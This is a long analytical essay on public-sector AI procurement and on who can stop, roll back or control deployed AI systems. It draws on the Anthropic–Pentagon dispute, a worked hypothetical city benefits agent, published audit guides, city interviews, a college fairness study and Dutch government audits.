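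The argument against vendor vetoes is strongest when time is short. A missile defence crew may have minutes to act, which is too little time to negotiate with a company or find another model. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. An elected government, unlike a company, is also accountable to voters for its military decisions.

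This argument supports a firm rule against remote shutdowns and unexpected refusals in critical systems. It is less convincing against a written ban that both sides understand, because a commander who knows that Claude is unavailable for autonomous attacks can plan to use something else. The ban may be inconvenient or expensive, but it does not suddenly stop a running system.

The case is harder when the department gets Claude through a contractor. The contractor could build Claude into a targeting tool without mentioning the usage policy, and the department would then plan around a tool whose limits it doesn't know. Government lawyers argued that ordinary procurement powers were too weak against subcontractors, although Lin noted that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that other rules appeared to address it. Requiring disclosure of every supplier's use restrictions before award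 would address the problem more directly than excluding a supplier.

A vendor's right to sell on limited terms is also fairly secure in principle. In the March *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin wrote that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the department could stop using Claude and find a vendor that accepted its terms. The D.C. Circuit did not order Anthropic to supply anything. The parties disputed how far the government may go beyond declining to buy.

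How a dispute over a limit can be resolved depends on the reason for the limit. When Amodei said that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, he was stating what the product can safely do, as any manufacturer does. The developer knows the model's failures best, but the department knows more about weapons, and joint tests could narrow the disagreement. Anthropic also said that abandoning the limits would betray its founding purpose. No test can settle that objection, and the only practical remedy is for the two sides to stop working together.

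Lawfare, a legal news site, acknowledged early on that Claude raised "concerning vendor reliability issues" but doubted that the designation was lawful. The Pentagon could have addressed the reliability concern by not renewing the contract and planning a transition. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would instead cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department, and several billion dollars in 2026. A company with less money might have accepted any terms, and later buyers would then know less about what developers think their models cannot do.

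The government also had reason to want an orderly transition. Hegseth declared Anthropic a security risk but required it to keep serving the department for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A buyer that depends on a system needs a contractual right to continued service while it leaves, even if it chose to leave.

### Who may stop a running system

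The rulings concern whether the department could exclude a supplier, and they give little guidance on either side's rights under a contract that is still running. Neither court had to decide whether a developer may switch off a military system because the user has broken the developer's policy. Anthropic never tried to do this and, on the evidence, could not have.

The Defense Production Act is equally untested on this point. Hegseth threatened to use it to obtain Claude without restrictions but did not follow through, so no court considered whether the government could compel a developer to supply a model on those terms. Forcing the company to retrain the model so that it stopped refusing certain tasks would go further, and the threat did not clearly include this.

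The litigation concerned whether Anthropic could stop Claude. It also did not address whether the people operating the system, such as a duty officer, could do so. A military unit could be free of vendor vetoes and still have no one on shift with the authority to halt an agent that is misreading radar data. The "any lawful use" policy does not settle who may interrupt a model, because it covers only what the department may do with one.

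Vendor control is a more pressing question under OpenAI's agreement because OpenAI appears to have some means of intervening. The company has said it could terminate the contract if the department broke its terms, but termination is slower than a filter, which acts at once. The published extracts do not specify whether an officer could override a filter that blocked a lawful request during an operation, or whether OpenAI would have to turn the filter off at the department's request.

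## How does a reviewer check a contract before the system is bought?

Pentagon officials accused Anthropic of being able to switch off Claude remotely, a charge the company could easily have answered if anyone had asked. An ordinary buyer can ask such questions before signing, while it still has competing bidders and can change the terms. A *scope check* is a review of whether the *contracted scope* (the uses, functions, services and access the contract covers) leaves the operator able to halt or alter the system. Unlike a normal legal review, it also covers the technical means of stopping the system and the people who would use them.

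### Who does the checking

The contracting officer knows which documents the city is about to sign and can ask for changes. Lawyers can work out which clause prevails if two conflict, and security staff know who holds each password and key. The benefits office knows what happens to claimants when the agent stops, and safety staff know what happens when a machine stops. If they work separately, the lawyer may approve the right to pause payments while the security engineer notes that the product can't pause them, and neither learns of the conflict. One person should collect all the answers. An outside auditor can also help, because the staff who chose a product usually want the purchase to go ahead.

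The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which helps the US military adopt commercial technology, first published its guidelines in 2021. They consist of worksheets that vendors and officials complete when they plan, develop and deploy an AI system. DIU's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* describes a trial with 11 vendors. Each project had a programme manager, a technical expert and help from a team of technical and ethics specialists. The reviews tended to work best when a technical expert led them and the programme manager coordinated.

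DIU roughly estimated that each worksheet would take two to six hours at each stage, or six to eighteen hours per project, not counting meetings. That is little time for reviewing an agent that pays rent, but probably too much for a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits. DIU recommended starting with a short risk assessment to decide how much review a project needs. It also advised buyers to put the review in the initial statement of work so that vendors can include it in their price.

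### What published guides cover

NIST's *Manage*, the part of its voluntary playbook on responding to risks, gives fairly detailed advice about halting a system. It advises organisations to set thresholds for bypassing or deactivating the system, prepare a backup, and work out what else would be affected. After a halt, they should preserve the evidence, look for the root cause, and apply criteria for putting the system back into use. For systems bought from other companies, NIST suggests verifying that there are contingency plans and watching for warning signs, such as irregular releases or sparse documentation. But its list of actions for those systems doesn't include checking whether the contract permits a shutdown.

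GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is a framework for auditors as well as managers, so it lists questions, audit procedures and types of evidence to collect. None of its key practices specifically covers halting a system, but an auditor could examine the subject under the practice on roles, which calls for delegated authority and "timely corrections", or the one on human supervision.

The US Defense Department's Responsible AI Toolkit incorporates both DIU's worksheets and NIST's framework, according to CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024). One of the toolkit's questions, listed in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, is "Is there a process for system rollback and/or stoppage?" The question is relevant, but a vendor can simply answer yes, and DIU found that vendors' first answers were often too short to assess.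 A reviewer would learn more by asking when the vendor last rolled back a customer's system and how long it took.

The engineering association IEEE (2025) published a standard for buying AI, IEEE 3119, which it sells for $172. The standard covers defining the problem, evaluating vendors, negotiating the contract and monitoring it afterwards. According to IEEE SA's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement*, the association began the project in 2021 because governments had no shared definitions or process for buying AI. For a scope check, the standard is a reminder to ask about control before inviting bids, when the answers can still affect which vendor wins.

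The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract management for AI technology* divides its questions among procurement staff, the department that uses the system, and technical staff. The questions are about running a contract well, and stopping the system comes up only indirectly, in advice to prepare for decommissioning.

| Guide | Halting | Changing | Buying from a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Thresholds, assigned responsibilities and a backup | Criteria for redeploying an updated system | Contingency plans for critical third-party systems |
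| GAO | Delegated authority and procedures for human supervision | Acceptable limits for drift, and a record of corrections | Access to test results and change logs for outside assessors |
| Tradewind AI (Defense toolkit) | Procedures to disengage or deactivate a system | Rollback, and a new assessment after major changes | Usage rights, audit access, and agreement on who is responsible for failures |
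| Open Contracting Partnership | Preparation for decommissioning | Change orders | Regular checks that the contract is still good value |

These guides mostly treat stopping a system as a matter of internal organisation, and contracts as a matter of price, documents and dependence on the vendor. In a scope check, the reviewer has to connect the two by asking whether the contract allows the person the city put in charge to do what the city expects.

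The procedure below combines the guides and contract terms discussed earlier. No public body has issued or endorsed it.

### Collecting the documents and mapping access

Suppose the city is about to buy an agent for its benefits office. The contract described here and all its figures are invented. The agent decides ten claims an hour and takes about a dozen actions on each, such as opening a file, sending a letter or approving a payment. That makes about 120 actions an hour. The city pays $200,000 every 30 days. The agent's program runs on the vendor's servers, but every tool it uses, including email, belongs to the city.

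The reviewer starts with the order form and follows every link and cross-reference until no new document turns up. The order form refers to the vendor's master terms, which incorporate a support policy and an acceptable use policy. The acceptable use policy links to the developer's usage policy. The reviewer saves a dated copy of each document, because the vendor may later change the linked pages.

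The reviewer also reads the sales proposal, although the master terms exclude it from the contract. In the proposal, the vendor promised to halt the agent within 30 minutes of a call. The binding documents don't include this promise, so the city can't rely on it unless someone adds it to the order form.

Next, the reviewer records where each part of the system runs, who can log in as an administrator, and who keeps the logs and backups. NIST recommends keeping records of third-party components and including pre-trained models in the inventory. The city should ask the vendor for a list of every credential the agent holds, and have its own security staff produce a second list from the city's systems. If the vendor lists six credentials and the city's staff find eight, withdrawing the six would leave two that still work, which might belong to sub-agents or to an engineer who has left.

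### The control table

The reviewer then fills in a table with a row for each act that might be needed. Time runs from when someone notices the problem to when the act takes effect. The table might look like this for the contract as the vendor offered it.

| Act | Right | Means | Authorised person | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause payments only | None | None | Nobody | Not possible | Not applicable |
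| Withdraw credentials | Only by asking the vendor | The vendor's administrator account | The department head | 4 hours 45 minutes | Fees continue, plus $3,000 a day for staff |
| Isolate for inspection | None | The vendor's servers | Nobody in the city | Unknown | Unknown |
| Roll back a version | For 90 days after an update | The vendor, if the developer still supplies the old model | The contracting officer | Two working days | No charge |
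| Change settings | Yes | The city's administration page | A benefits supervisor | Minutes | Staff time for testing |
| Retrain | By change order | The vendor and developer | The contracting officer | Weeks | The vendor's quote |
| End the service | On 60 days' notice | Either party can close the account | The contracting officer | 60 days | $400,000 in fees |
| Decommission | Yes, after termination | An export tool | The records manager | 30 days | Staff time |

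Each cell needs its own kind of evidence: a clause number for the right, a demonstration for the means, and a name and telephone number for the authorised person. For the authorised person column, the reviewer can use a question from Tradewind AI's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire* about who is responsible for triaging an incident once someone has flagged it. The person who first hears of a fault may not be able to act on it, and calling someone who can takes time.

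If nobody has measured how long a control takes to work, the reviewer should enter the time in the table as unknown, even if the vendor's brochure promises that it works immediately. One bad entry can also make the rest of a row useless. For example, the city has a 90-day right to roll back free of charge, but only the contracting officer, who works office hours, can use it. If the agent goes wrong on Friday night, the request waits until Monday, and the old version returns on Wednesday at the earliest.

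The first row is the most worrying because payments are the function the city is most likely to need to stop. The reviewer could ask the vendor to build a pause function. Since the payment system belongs to the city, security staff might instead give the agent a separate key for payments, which the city could withdraw while the agent continues to read claims.

### Conflicts and subcontractors

Some cells have two possible answers because the documents disagree. In the invented contract, the order form gives the vendor one hour to act on an urgent request, but the support policy gives it four. The master terms rank linked policies above the order form, so the reviewer has to enter four hours. Without an order of precedence, a careful reviewer would still enter four, because the city can't count on persuading the vendor during an emergency that the one-hour limit applies. The simplest correction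 is to rank the order form first, but the parties could also put all the halting terms in a schedule that overrides every other document.

The reviewer also has to trace each right down the supply chain, checking which companies must act for it to work and whether they have promised to. The vendor has promised 90 days of rollback, but its terms with the model's developer let the developer retire any version on 30 days' notice. If the developer gives notice on the day of an update, the city can roll back for 30 days, and for the other 60 it has only a claim for breach of contract. Unless the developer also commits to 90 days, the table should show 30 days.

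A related question in the Defense toolkit, from Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, is whether the buyer and its suppliers have agreed who is responsible when a purchased system goes wrong, "depending on the scenario". The reviewer can find gaps by asking the city, vendor and developer separately what each would do if the agent began paying the wrong tenants at midnight. If the vendor and developer each expect the other to notice the error, nobody is monitoring for it.

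### What better clauses would save

Suppose the agent starts applying the wrong rent limit, and someone notices after 10 minutes. Under the contract as offered, only the department head may ask for a halt, and getting their approval takes 45 minutes. The vendor then takes the full four hours the contract allows. The agent takes two actions a minute, so in 295 minutes it takes 590 actions, affecting about 49 claims.

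If the duty manager can withdraw the agent's credentials within five minutes of noticing the fault, the agent takes 30 actions in total, affecting two or three claims. To get this result, the city needs both the authority and the access.

| Arrangement | Minutes until the agent stops | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Contract as offered | 10 + 45 + 240 = 295 | 590 |
| Duty manager may ask, but the vendor has to act | 10 + 240 = 250 | 500 |
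| City controls the credentials, but the department head has to approve | 10 + 45 + 5 = 60 | 120 |
| Duty manager may withdraw the credentials | 10 + 5 = 15 | 30 |

The cost of switching the agent off depends on whether the vendor's fees continue. Suppose the city keeps the agent off for 14 days and hires ten temporary staff at $300 a day each. At twenty minutes a claim, each can decide 24 claims in an eight-hour day, so together they match the agent's 240. The staff cost $3,000 a day, or $42,000 in total. The city spends only that amount if the fees stop, but about $135,000 if they continue, because it also pays the vendor $93,333 for a service it isn't using.

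These invented clause changes would produce the better figures.

| Subject | As offered | As changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may halt | "The Customer's department head may request a suspension." | "The manager on duty, or a named deputy, may suspend use at any time." | Saves 45 minutes |
| How the halt happens | "The Vendor will act on requests under its support policy." | "The Customer may withdraw any credential without notice. The Vendor will provide an administrator account for this purpose." | Cuts four hours to five minutes |
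| Fees | "Fees remain payable during a suspension." | "The Customer owes no fees for a period of suspension." | Saves about $93,000 over 14 days |
| Precedence | "Linked policies prevail over the order form." | "This schedule prevails over every other document." | Keeps the support policy from undoing the other changes |

The city also has to change its own rules, because the first clause is useless if an internal policy still requires the duty manager to wait for the department head.

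Stopping the fees would reward the city for halting the agent, as vendors fear. The city would normally pay $93,333 in fees for those 14 days. If the fees stop, a halt saves the city about $51,000, even after it pays the temporary staff. If the fees continue, a halt costs the city an extra $42,000, which is enough to discourage a frivolous halt but probably not a necessary one. The compromise suggested earlier, a refund if the vendor caused the fault, would keep most of that deterrent.

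The action counts all assume that someone notices the fault within 10 minutes. If it begins at 10 pm and nobody looks until 8 am, the agent takes 1,200 actions before the duty manager knows about it, and the improved clauses make little difference. DIU found that military buyers often lacked the people or tools to monitor vendors' performance and relied on vendors to monitor themselves. They also rarely budgeted for monitoring. The reviewer should therefore check the monitoring budget as well as the contract.

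### Rehearsing a stop and a rollback

The times in the table are only promises until someone tests them by rehearsing a stop and rollback. The best time to do this is before *acceptance*, the city's formal confirmation that the system meets the contract, which entitles the vendor to its payment. If the rehearsal fails then, the vendor has a strong reason to fix the problem. The contract should therefore make a successful stop and rollback a condition of acceptance.

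City staff can start with a copy of the agent that works on fictitious claims. They load a wrong rent table without telling the duty manager when, then wait to see how the manager responds. They should, however, tell the vendor's security team about the test. Open Contracting Partnership warns that technical staff sometimes test for vulnerabilities without going through the proper channels, which sets off the vendor's security alerts and interrupts the service.

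Suppose the wrong table goes in at 10:00, and the duty manager notices at 10:10 and withdraws the credentials at 10:14. The vendor's dashboard shows the agent as stopped, but the email server's log shows that the last letter went out at 10:17, because the city's mail system had already accepted several letters and was sending them in batches. It therefore took 17 minutes from the error to stop the letters. The reviewer should check the logs of the systems the agent acts on as well as the vendor's dashboard.

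A rollback takes longer to test. The staff run 500 past claims with verified answers through the current version, restore the earlier one and run the claims again. They compare the second set of results with those the earlier version gave when it was in use. Large differences suggest that the old model was restored without the instructions or data formats it needs. A new customer has no earlier version, so it can ask the vendor to install the previous release first and then update it. Staff should also check that they can return to the current version.

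The temporary staff also need a one-day rehearsal, so that the city knows before a halt how long they take to process a claim. If a claim takes them 30 minutes instead of 20, the city needs 15 people to keep up, and a 14-day halt costs $63,000 in staff instead of $42,000.

One successful rehearsal is weak evidence that a stop works reliably. A stop that fails one time in five still has an 80% chance of working in a single rehearsal and a 33% chance of working in five in a row. Repeating the test at the same hour also misses problems that appear only at night or when the deputy is on duty. The city should vary the conditions and record who took part, what they did and how long each stage took, so that an auditor can check the result later.

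### Repeating the check

A completed table starts to go out of date as soon as the vendor changes something. The Defense toolkit recommends updating assessments when a system gains new functions, its developers use training data unlike the original, or the context changes. Tradewind AI notes that the department's rules require a new review of some weapons. A variant of an approved autonomous weapon needs another senior review if, for example, its algorithms or intended targets differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

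Cities might adopt a milder form of the idea. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis based on work in Montréal, argues that cities should periodically *re-commission* their AI systems, deciding again whether and how to use them. It proposes contract clauses on re-commissioning, updates and retirement.

For most updates, the reviewer needs to check only the affected rows. If the vendor enables the agent to send text messages, for instance, there is a new credential to withdraw and a new kind of unfinished action, but the fee terms stay the same. A change of developer or cloud host affects nearly every row. Changes inside the city matter too, because a table that names a duty manager who left in March is wrong even if the software hasn't changed.

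The reviewer should do the full check several months before each renewal. The vendor wants the renewal, so the city regains some of the bargaining power it had before it first signed. If the review starts only a week before the contract expires, the city can't realistically threaten to leave.

### Where the check can fail

Reviewers often can't see how an AI system works. GAO notes that a system may be inherently hard to understand or that its vendor may keep its workings secret. In DIU's trial, one vendor hesitated to explain how it checked for bias because it feared revealing how its algorithm worked. DIU resolved the concern by promising confidentiality and asking for a description of the vendor's measurements instead of its source code.

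A reviewer needs little inside access to check whether the system has stopped, because most of the relevant activity happens outside the model. The city's logs show whether letters and payments stopped, but not whether copies of the agent are still running or actions are still waiting on the vendor's servers. The city therefore needs a written list of these copies and actions. For a sensitive system, it also needs an independent engineer who may inspect the servers under a confidentiality agreement.

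Small buyers may find every gap in a contract but be unable to fix any, because the vendor offers everyone the same terms. Open Contracting Partnership advises buyers to be realistic about what vendors can accept, since impossible demands can prolong or end negotiations. But a buyer can improve some rows of the table on its own. In the invented contract, the city could put a gateway it controls between the agent and the city's own systems. If the duty manager can close the gateway in five minutes, the city gets the 30-action result even if the vendor keeps the administrator account, although the city will still be paying fees.

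If none of this is possible, the buyer can give the agent less to do. An agent that only drafts letters for staff to send needs far weaker controls than one that approves payments. A small town could also buy jointly with neighbouring towns, or choose a less capable product that it can stop.

A real emergency is messier than a rehearsal. The staff who practised may be on holiday, and the first alarm may suggest the wrong cause, as it arguably did when Knight Capital's staff removed the new code from the servers where it was working correctly. The city can make rehearsals harder by leaving out the most experienced person or giving misleading information about the fault. It should also allow extra time in its estimates. If withdrawing the credentials takes fifteen minutes in a real emergency, three times as long as planned, the agent takes 50 actions before it stops instead of 30, which is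 still far fewer than it would take during a four-hour wait for the vendor.

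## What have reviews found once systems were in use?

It is hard to find out how much control buyers have after signing a contract, because many contracts aren't public and neither buyers nor suppliers have much reason to publicise a halt that went badly. Most of the evidence comes from people who were looking for problems, so it can show how control fails but not how often.

### What US city employees described

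For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in IT or innovation departments. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves.

The cities had to sign a contract before they could use a system, because vendors kept it behind a paywall. They often didn't renegotiate afterwards, and once the system had caused harm, three employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. Such a city cannot rehearse stopping the system before signing, so it depends on the rehearsal before it accepts the system.

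One city that was struggling to reach its vendor checked the contract and found that it allowed at most five support calls. Suppose the benefits office had such a contract and only the vendor could withdraw the agent's credentials. The office might use up its calls on login problems and then have no way to stop the agent when it started paying the wrong people. A contract should keep emergency requests separate from ordinary support and put no limit on them.

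Cities acquired many AI tools without a negotiation in which anyone could ask for a halting clause. Employees could buy cheap tools with a city purchasing card, sign up for free ones or accept donated ones. Cities also "piggybacked" on contracts that other governments had negotiated. In these cases, they usually accepted the vendor's terms unchanged, so the GovAI Coalition's template agreement could not have helped. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities by such routes. This is plausible, but it rests on interviews, not a count of purchases.

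One city's IT director, called Adrian in the study, said his department struggled to find out about small purchases before colleagues made them. The department can't stop a tool it doesn't know about. Another city sent every vendor arrangement, including donations, through a central review. This takes staff time, but it gives the reviewers a list of what the city is running.

Vendors also added AI to products that cities already used. Two employees described vendors that refused to let the city opt out of new AI features, and six had trouble disabling features built into software the city needed. The cities had no right to refuse the features and often no way to turn them off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. This is the remedy Hart and Moore described, dropping the whole firm. It works for video calls, which several companies sell, but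 a city could hardly abandon its payroll system over an unwanted AI assistant.

The interviews also show that reviewers' power to block a purchase depends on the authority their city gives them. When a vendor told an IT director called Rebecca that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she refused the purchase. She could do so because her city had made AI review a compulsory approval step. In other cities, reviewers had no say over the final decision, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. Those reviewers probably have no more power to halt a system once their colleagues rely on it.

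An official with full authority to stop a system still needs to know when something is wrong with it. Vendors often provided no evaluations after deployment. One department using a gunshot detection system received neither performance figures nor advice on measuring performance, so its staff had to create their own metrics. Four of the 19 employees said they evaluated systems themselves, while seven thought the vendor should do it. A vendor has a reason not to look hard for its own mistakes, so a city that leaves monitoring to the vendor may be slow to discover that a system needs to be stopped.

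Johnson and colleagues interviewed no vendors, and a refusal that seemed unreasonable to a city might have had a good explanation. Some vendors were helpful. One openly described the limits of its autonomous drones, and the city then kept them out of places where they would have been inaccurate. Johnson and colleagues found participants through personal contacts, so their sample had too many large cities, and small towns probably have less control. They didn't compare cities that could halt their systems with those that couldn't, so the interviews can't show how much a better clause would have helped.

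### What a college can repair without the model

When a vendor won't change its model, a buyer can still change how it uses the model's output. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps a college that uses an *early warning system*. Such a system predicts which new students are unlikely to finish their programmes, so that advisers can contact them early.

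One study examined a public college in Ontario, Canada, that had bought a platform to build its prediction model automatically. Staff can give the platform more data, but they cannot adjust the algorithm it chooses. The researchers say that contracts for vendor-supplied models tend to forbid customers from inspecting or modifying the model. A dean with full authority over advising would therefore lack both the right and the means to correct the model.

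The researchers could not experiment on the live system, so they trained a replica on the college's records and treated it as a vendor's system whose workings they could not see. Of 168,550 records of first-semester students, they used half to train the replica, a quarter to adjust its probabilities, and the remaining 42,138 for the test.

The replica flagged 24% of domestic students as at risk but only 8% of international students. Some of this gap is justified, because international students finished more often (about 84% compared with 66%, based on the reported error rates). But the replica also missed a larger share of the international students who needed help. It had predicted success for 56% of the international students who did not finish, compared with 44% of the domestic students who did not.

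The researchers then applied six published methods for making predictions fairer. The table shows the results of using each one to correct for residency. "Missed" is the share of international students who did not finish but whom the system had not flagged.

| Method | How it works | Predictions changed | Domestic flagged | International flagged | International missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 24% | 8% | 56% |
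| GetFair | Sets one new cut-off for everyone | 942 | 21% | 8% | 56% |
| Decoupled classifiers | Recalculates scores separately for each group | 0 | 24% | 8% | 56% |
| Reject option | Relabels borderline cases according to group | 1,141 | 29% | 8% | 58% |
| Modification with bias scores | Reverses predictions that appear biased | 76 | 24% | 9% | 55% |
| Bias mitigation | Uses a stand-in model to find and correct bias | 706 | 24% | 4% | 77% |
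| Group-balanced prediction | Sets a cut-off for each group so that it flags about half | 15,485 | 53% | 56% | 9% |

Bias mitigation did the most harm to international students, the group it was supposed to help. It took 706 of roughly 1,490 flagged international students off the list, and the reported error rates imply that around 580 of them did not finish. Struggling students who receive a favourable prediction don't get a call from an adviser. The method had assumed that the smaller group was disadvantaged and should receive more favourable predictions, but international students were the smaller group and already had the more favourable predictions.

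The reject option relied on the same assumption. When the researchers set it to favour the group with the lower predicted success instead, the gap between the groups fell from 16 percentage points to 8.6. But it then missed 50% of the domestic students who did not finish, up from 44%. Bias mitigation had no effect under the new setting.

Group-balanced prediction missed few struggling students, but only because it flagged more than half of all students. The researchers calculate that at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 flagged students to contact in the first weeks of term. The college's advisers could realistically handle perhaps 8% to 25% of students.

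A correction can also look successful while making things worse. Modification with bias scores nearly closed the gap between successful men and successful women in how often the system recognised them as likely to succeed, but it did so by predicting success for almost everybody. The share of struggling women it missed rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of struggling men from 41% to 73%. McConvey and colleagues call this *fairness theatre* because the dashboard figures improve while students lose support. A vendor could meet a contract's fairness target in the same way, so a buyer should ask how many people in each group the system wrongly flags and how many it wrongly passes over.

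McConvey and colleagues put much of the blame on procurement, but they didn't test a college that could retrain its system, so their experiment doesn't show how much better a college would do if it controlled the model. Some of these problems would remain even if it could retrain the system. Suppose 10 out of 100 international students and 30 out of 100 domestic students are going to drop out. A perfectly accurate system would flag 10 and 30. To flag 20 of each, even a college with access to the model's weights would have to flag ten international students who would stay and miss ten domestic students who would drop out.

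The vendor is also only partly responsible for the misdirected corrections. The college could see from its own data which group had the better predictions, and it could reset the assumption in the reject option without asking anyone. If it controlled the model, it could make other changes, such as leaving out postal codes or no longer counting transfers to other colleges as failures. These changes seem worthwhile, but nobody has measured their effect here.

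The results come from one college, and the researchers could not check whether their replica makes the same predictions as the real system. They consider the replica a favourable case because they balanced its training data, which a vendor might not do.

The college has much more power to stop the system than to improve it. Advisers can ignore the list, although they would then need another way to choose which students to call. A benefits office can more easily correct its agent's output, because many of its decisions have a right answer that a conventional program can check, while the college has no such check for predictions of which students will drop out.

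### What Dutch auditors found

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covers nine systems at nine public bodies. One of them awards housing benefit, much like the hypothetical city's agent. It pays automatically if an application meets every condition and passes all other applications to an official. The auditors assessed the systems on responsibilities, data and model, privacy, and IT controls. Six of the nine did not meet the requirements. The auditors chose systems with a large effect on the public and a high risk of misuse, so this failure rate does not represent Dutch government as a whole.

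Two of the nine bodies had outsourced both the development and the management of their algorithm, and both failed the audit. One of them, the National Office for Identity Data, used a supplier's algorithm to check the quality of passport photographs. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst*, the contract contained no clear terms about the algorithm, which became a "black box". The office could not check whether the algorithm still worked and did not know which features of a photo it used. If the algorithm had been rejecting more photos of people of one nationality, the office might not have found out. The auditors did not find that this had happened.

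The office's difficulty began because it had no contractual right to the information required to judge whether the algorithm needed changing. The F-35's maintainers had a similar problem with technical data.

The other outsourced system searches migration records to find out whether a person is already registered in the Netherlands. The supplier appears to have been another part of government, the IT service of the Dutch police. The migration directorate had no agreement on who was responsible for what. Public bodies need written terms with each other for the same reasons they need them with companies, even though they may trust each other more.

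In its 2021 audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit described a minister who had no information about the quality of one algorithm and referred the auditors to the supplier. Irrgang (2021), in *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit*, told a conference that algorithms from outside suppliers are harder to monitor and control. That year the Court recommended that public bodies put their agreements on algorithms in writing and continuously check that suppliers keep to them, and it repeated the recommendation in 2022.

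All six bodies that failed were unable to show that only the right employees could access or change the algorithm and its data. Four of the six had not outsourced their systems, so outsourcing was not the main problem. A body that runs its own software can stop or change it, but if it doesn't know who else can, somebody could alter a benefit rule without permission. A reviewer should therefore make the list of credentials and administrators for systems the buyer runs itself, as well as for those a vendor hosts. The Court also expects a body to be able to reverse a major change that turns out to harm people.

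### Why the failing systems stayed on

The state secretary for digitisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, asked the departments whether it was responsible to keep using the six systems while they fixed the problems, and all six stayed in use. The departments' answers are attached to the interior ministry's reply to the auditors, *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022).

| System | Main reasons for keeping it |
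|---|---|
| Passport photo checks | Poor photos could cause people trouble at borders, and staff can overrule the algorithm |
| Covid aid for businesses | Some businesses would get no aid or wait a long time for it |
| Housing benefit | General IT controls also protect the algorithm |
| Police crime forecasts | They concern neighbourhoods, not individuals, and a person always checks them |
| Searches of migration records | Officials might register more people twice or incorrectly |
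| State pension applications | The algorithm is simple, and staff review every rejection |

For the passport photos, the Covid aid and the migration records, part of the argument against stopping the system was that it would do too much damage. This may well have been true. A business that had closed during the pandemic would probably have preferred an imperfect algorithm to a long wait. But a body with no other way to do the work can always make this argument, however serious the fault. Even when it has the legal right and the technical means to halt the system, its officials will hesitate to leave people without money. A tested fallback process would have made it easier to judge honestly whether stopping would do too much damage.

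Van Huffelen also relied for answers on information and privacy officers who were not independent, because they worked for the organisations that used the systems or for their parent departments. Several of these organisations disputed the findings of the Netherlands Court of Audit. The police objected that the Court had applied the wrong privacy law and exaggerated the risk of their system. The Court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying and urged the responsible minister to step in (news release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The Court could recommend this, but the decision remained with the government.

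By the time the ministry replied, the identity office had acted on its contract problem by setting requirements for its supplier and starting to check them. Under the new procedure, the supplier may not alter the algorithm in a new version without the office's knowledge. This improvement suggests that a buyer can sometimes get better terms quickly, even after signing. But the supplier needs only to inform the office, not to get its consent. If a new version rejected more good photos, the office might have no right to refuse it. The office reported this improvement itself, and the ministry's letter includes no independent check.

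In answers published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's official publications service, the government later told parliament that it was preparing a common framework for using algorithms, based partly on the Court's criteria. Progress was slow. DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that a later audit counted 433 AI systems that the Dutch government was using or had tested. The government had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5% were in the official register of algorithms. A government that has not assessed a system is unlikely to have planned how to stop it, though these figures don't show who could stop the systems.

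### What happened when the Dutch government switched systems off

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined only algorithms still in use, so its nine cases cannot show how well halting a system works. But it had first selected some systems that turned out to be no longer in use, and it describes two of them.

From April 2013, the benefits department of the tax administration used a model to choose which applications its staff would check by hand. The department stopped using it in July 2020 because it did not comply with EU data protection law. The data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The Court's account does not suggest that the department had difficulty switching the model off. The more serious failure was that the department had used it for seven years.

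Stopping the model made errors harder to find, because it had directed a limited number of staff to the applications most likely to contain them. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 applications are wrong and staff can check 2,000. If they choose at random, they will find about 20 of the errors. With a model that is ten times better than chance, they will find about 200. Finding fewer errors doesn't justify using a discriminatory model, but it means the department needed more staff or a lawful way to choose which applications to check.

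The second system, a program that alerted municipalities to possible misuse of personal care budgets, never got beyond a trial. The Social Insurance Bank tested it in 2019 with promising results, but the health minister stopped the trial because using the program nationally would require a change in the law. The minister expected to know by the end of 2020 whether the government would propose one. At the beginning of 2022 there was still no decision, and officials were doing much of the work by hand.
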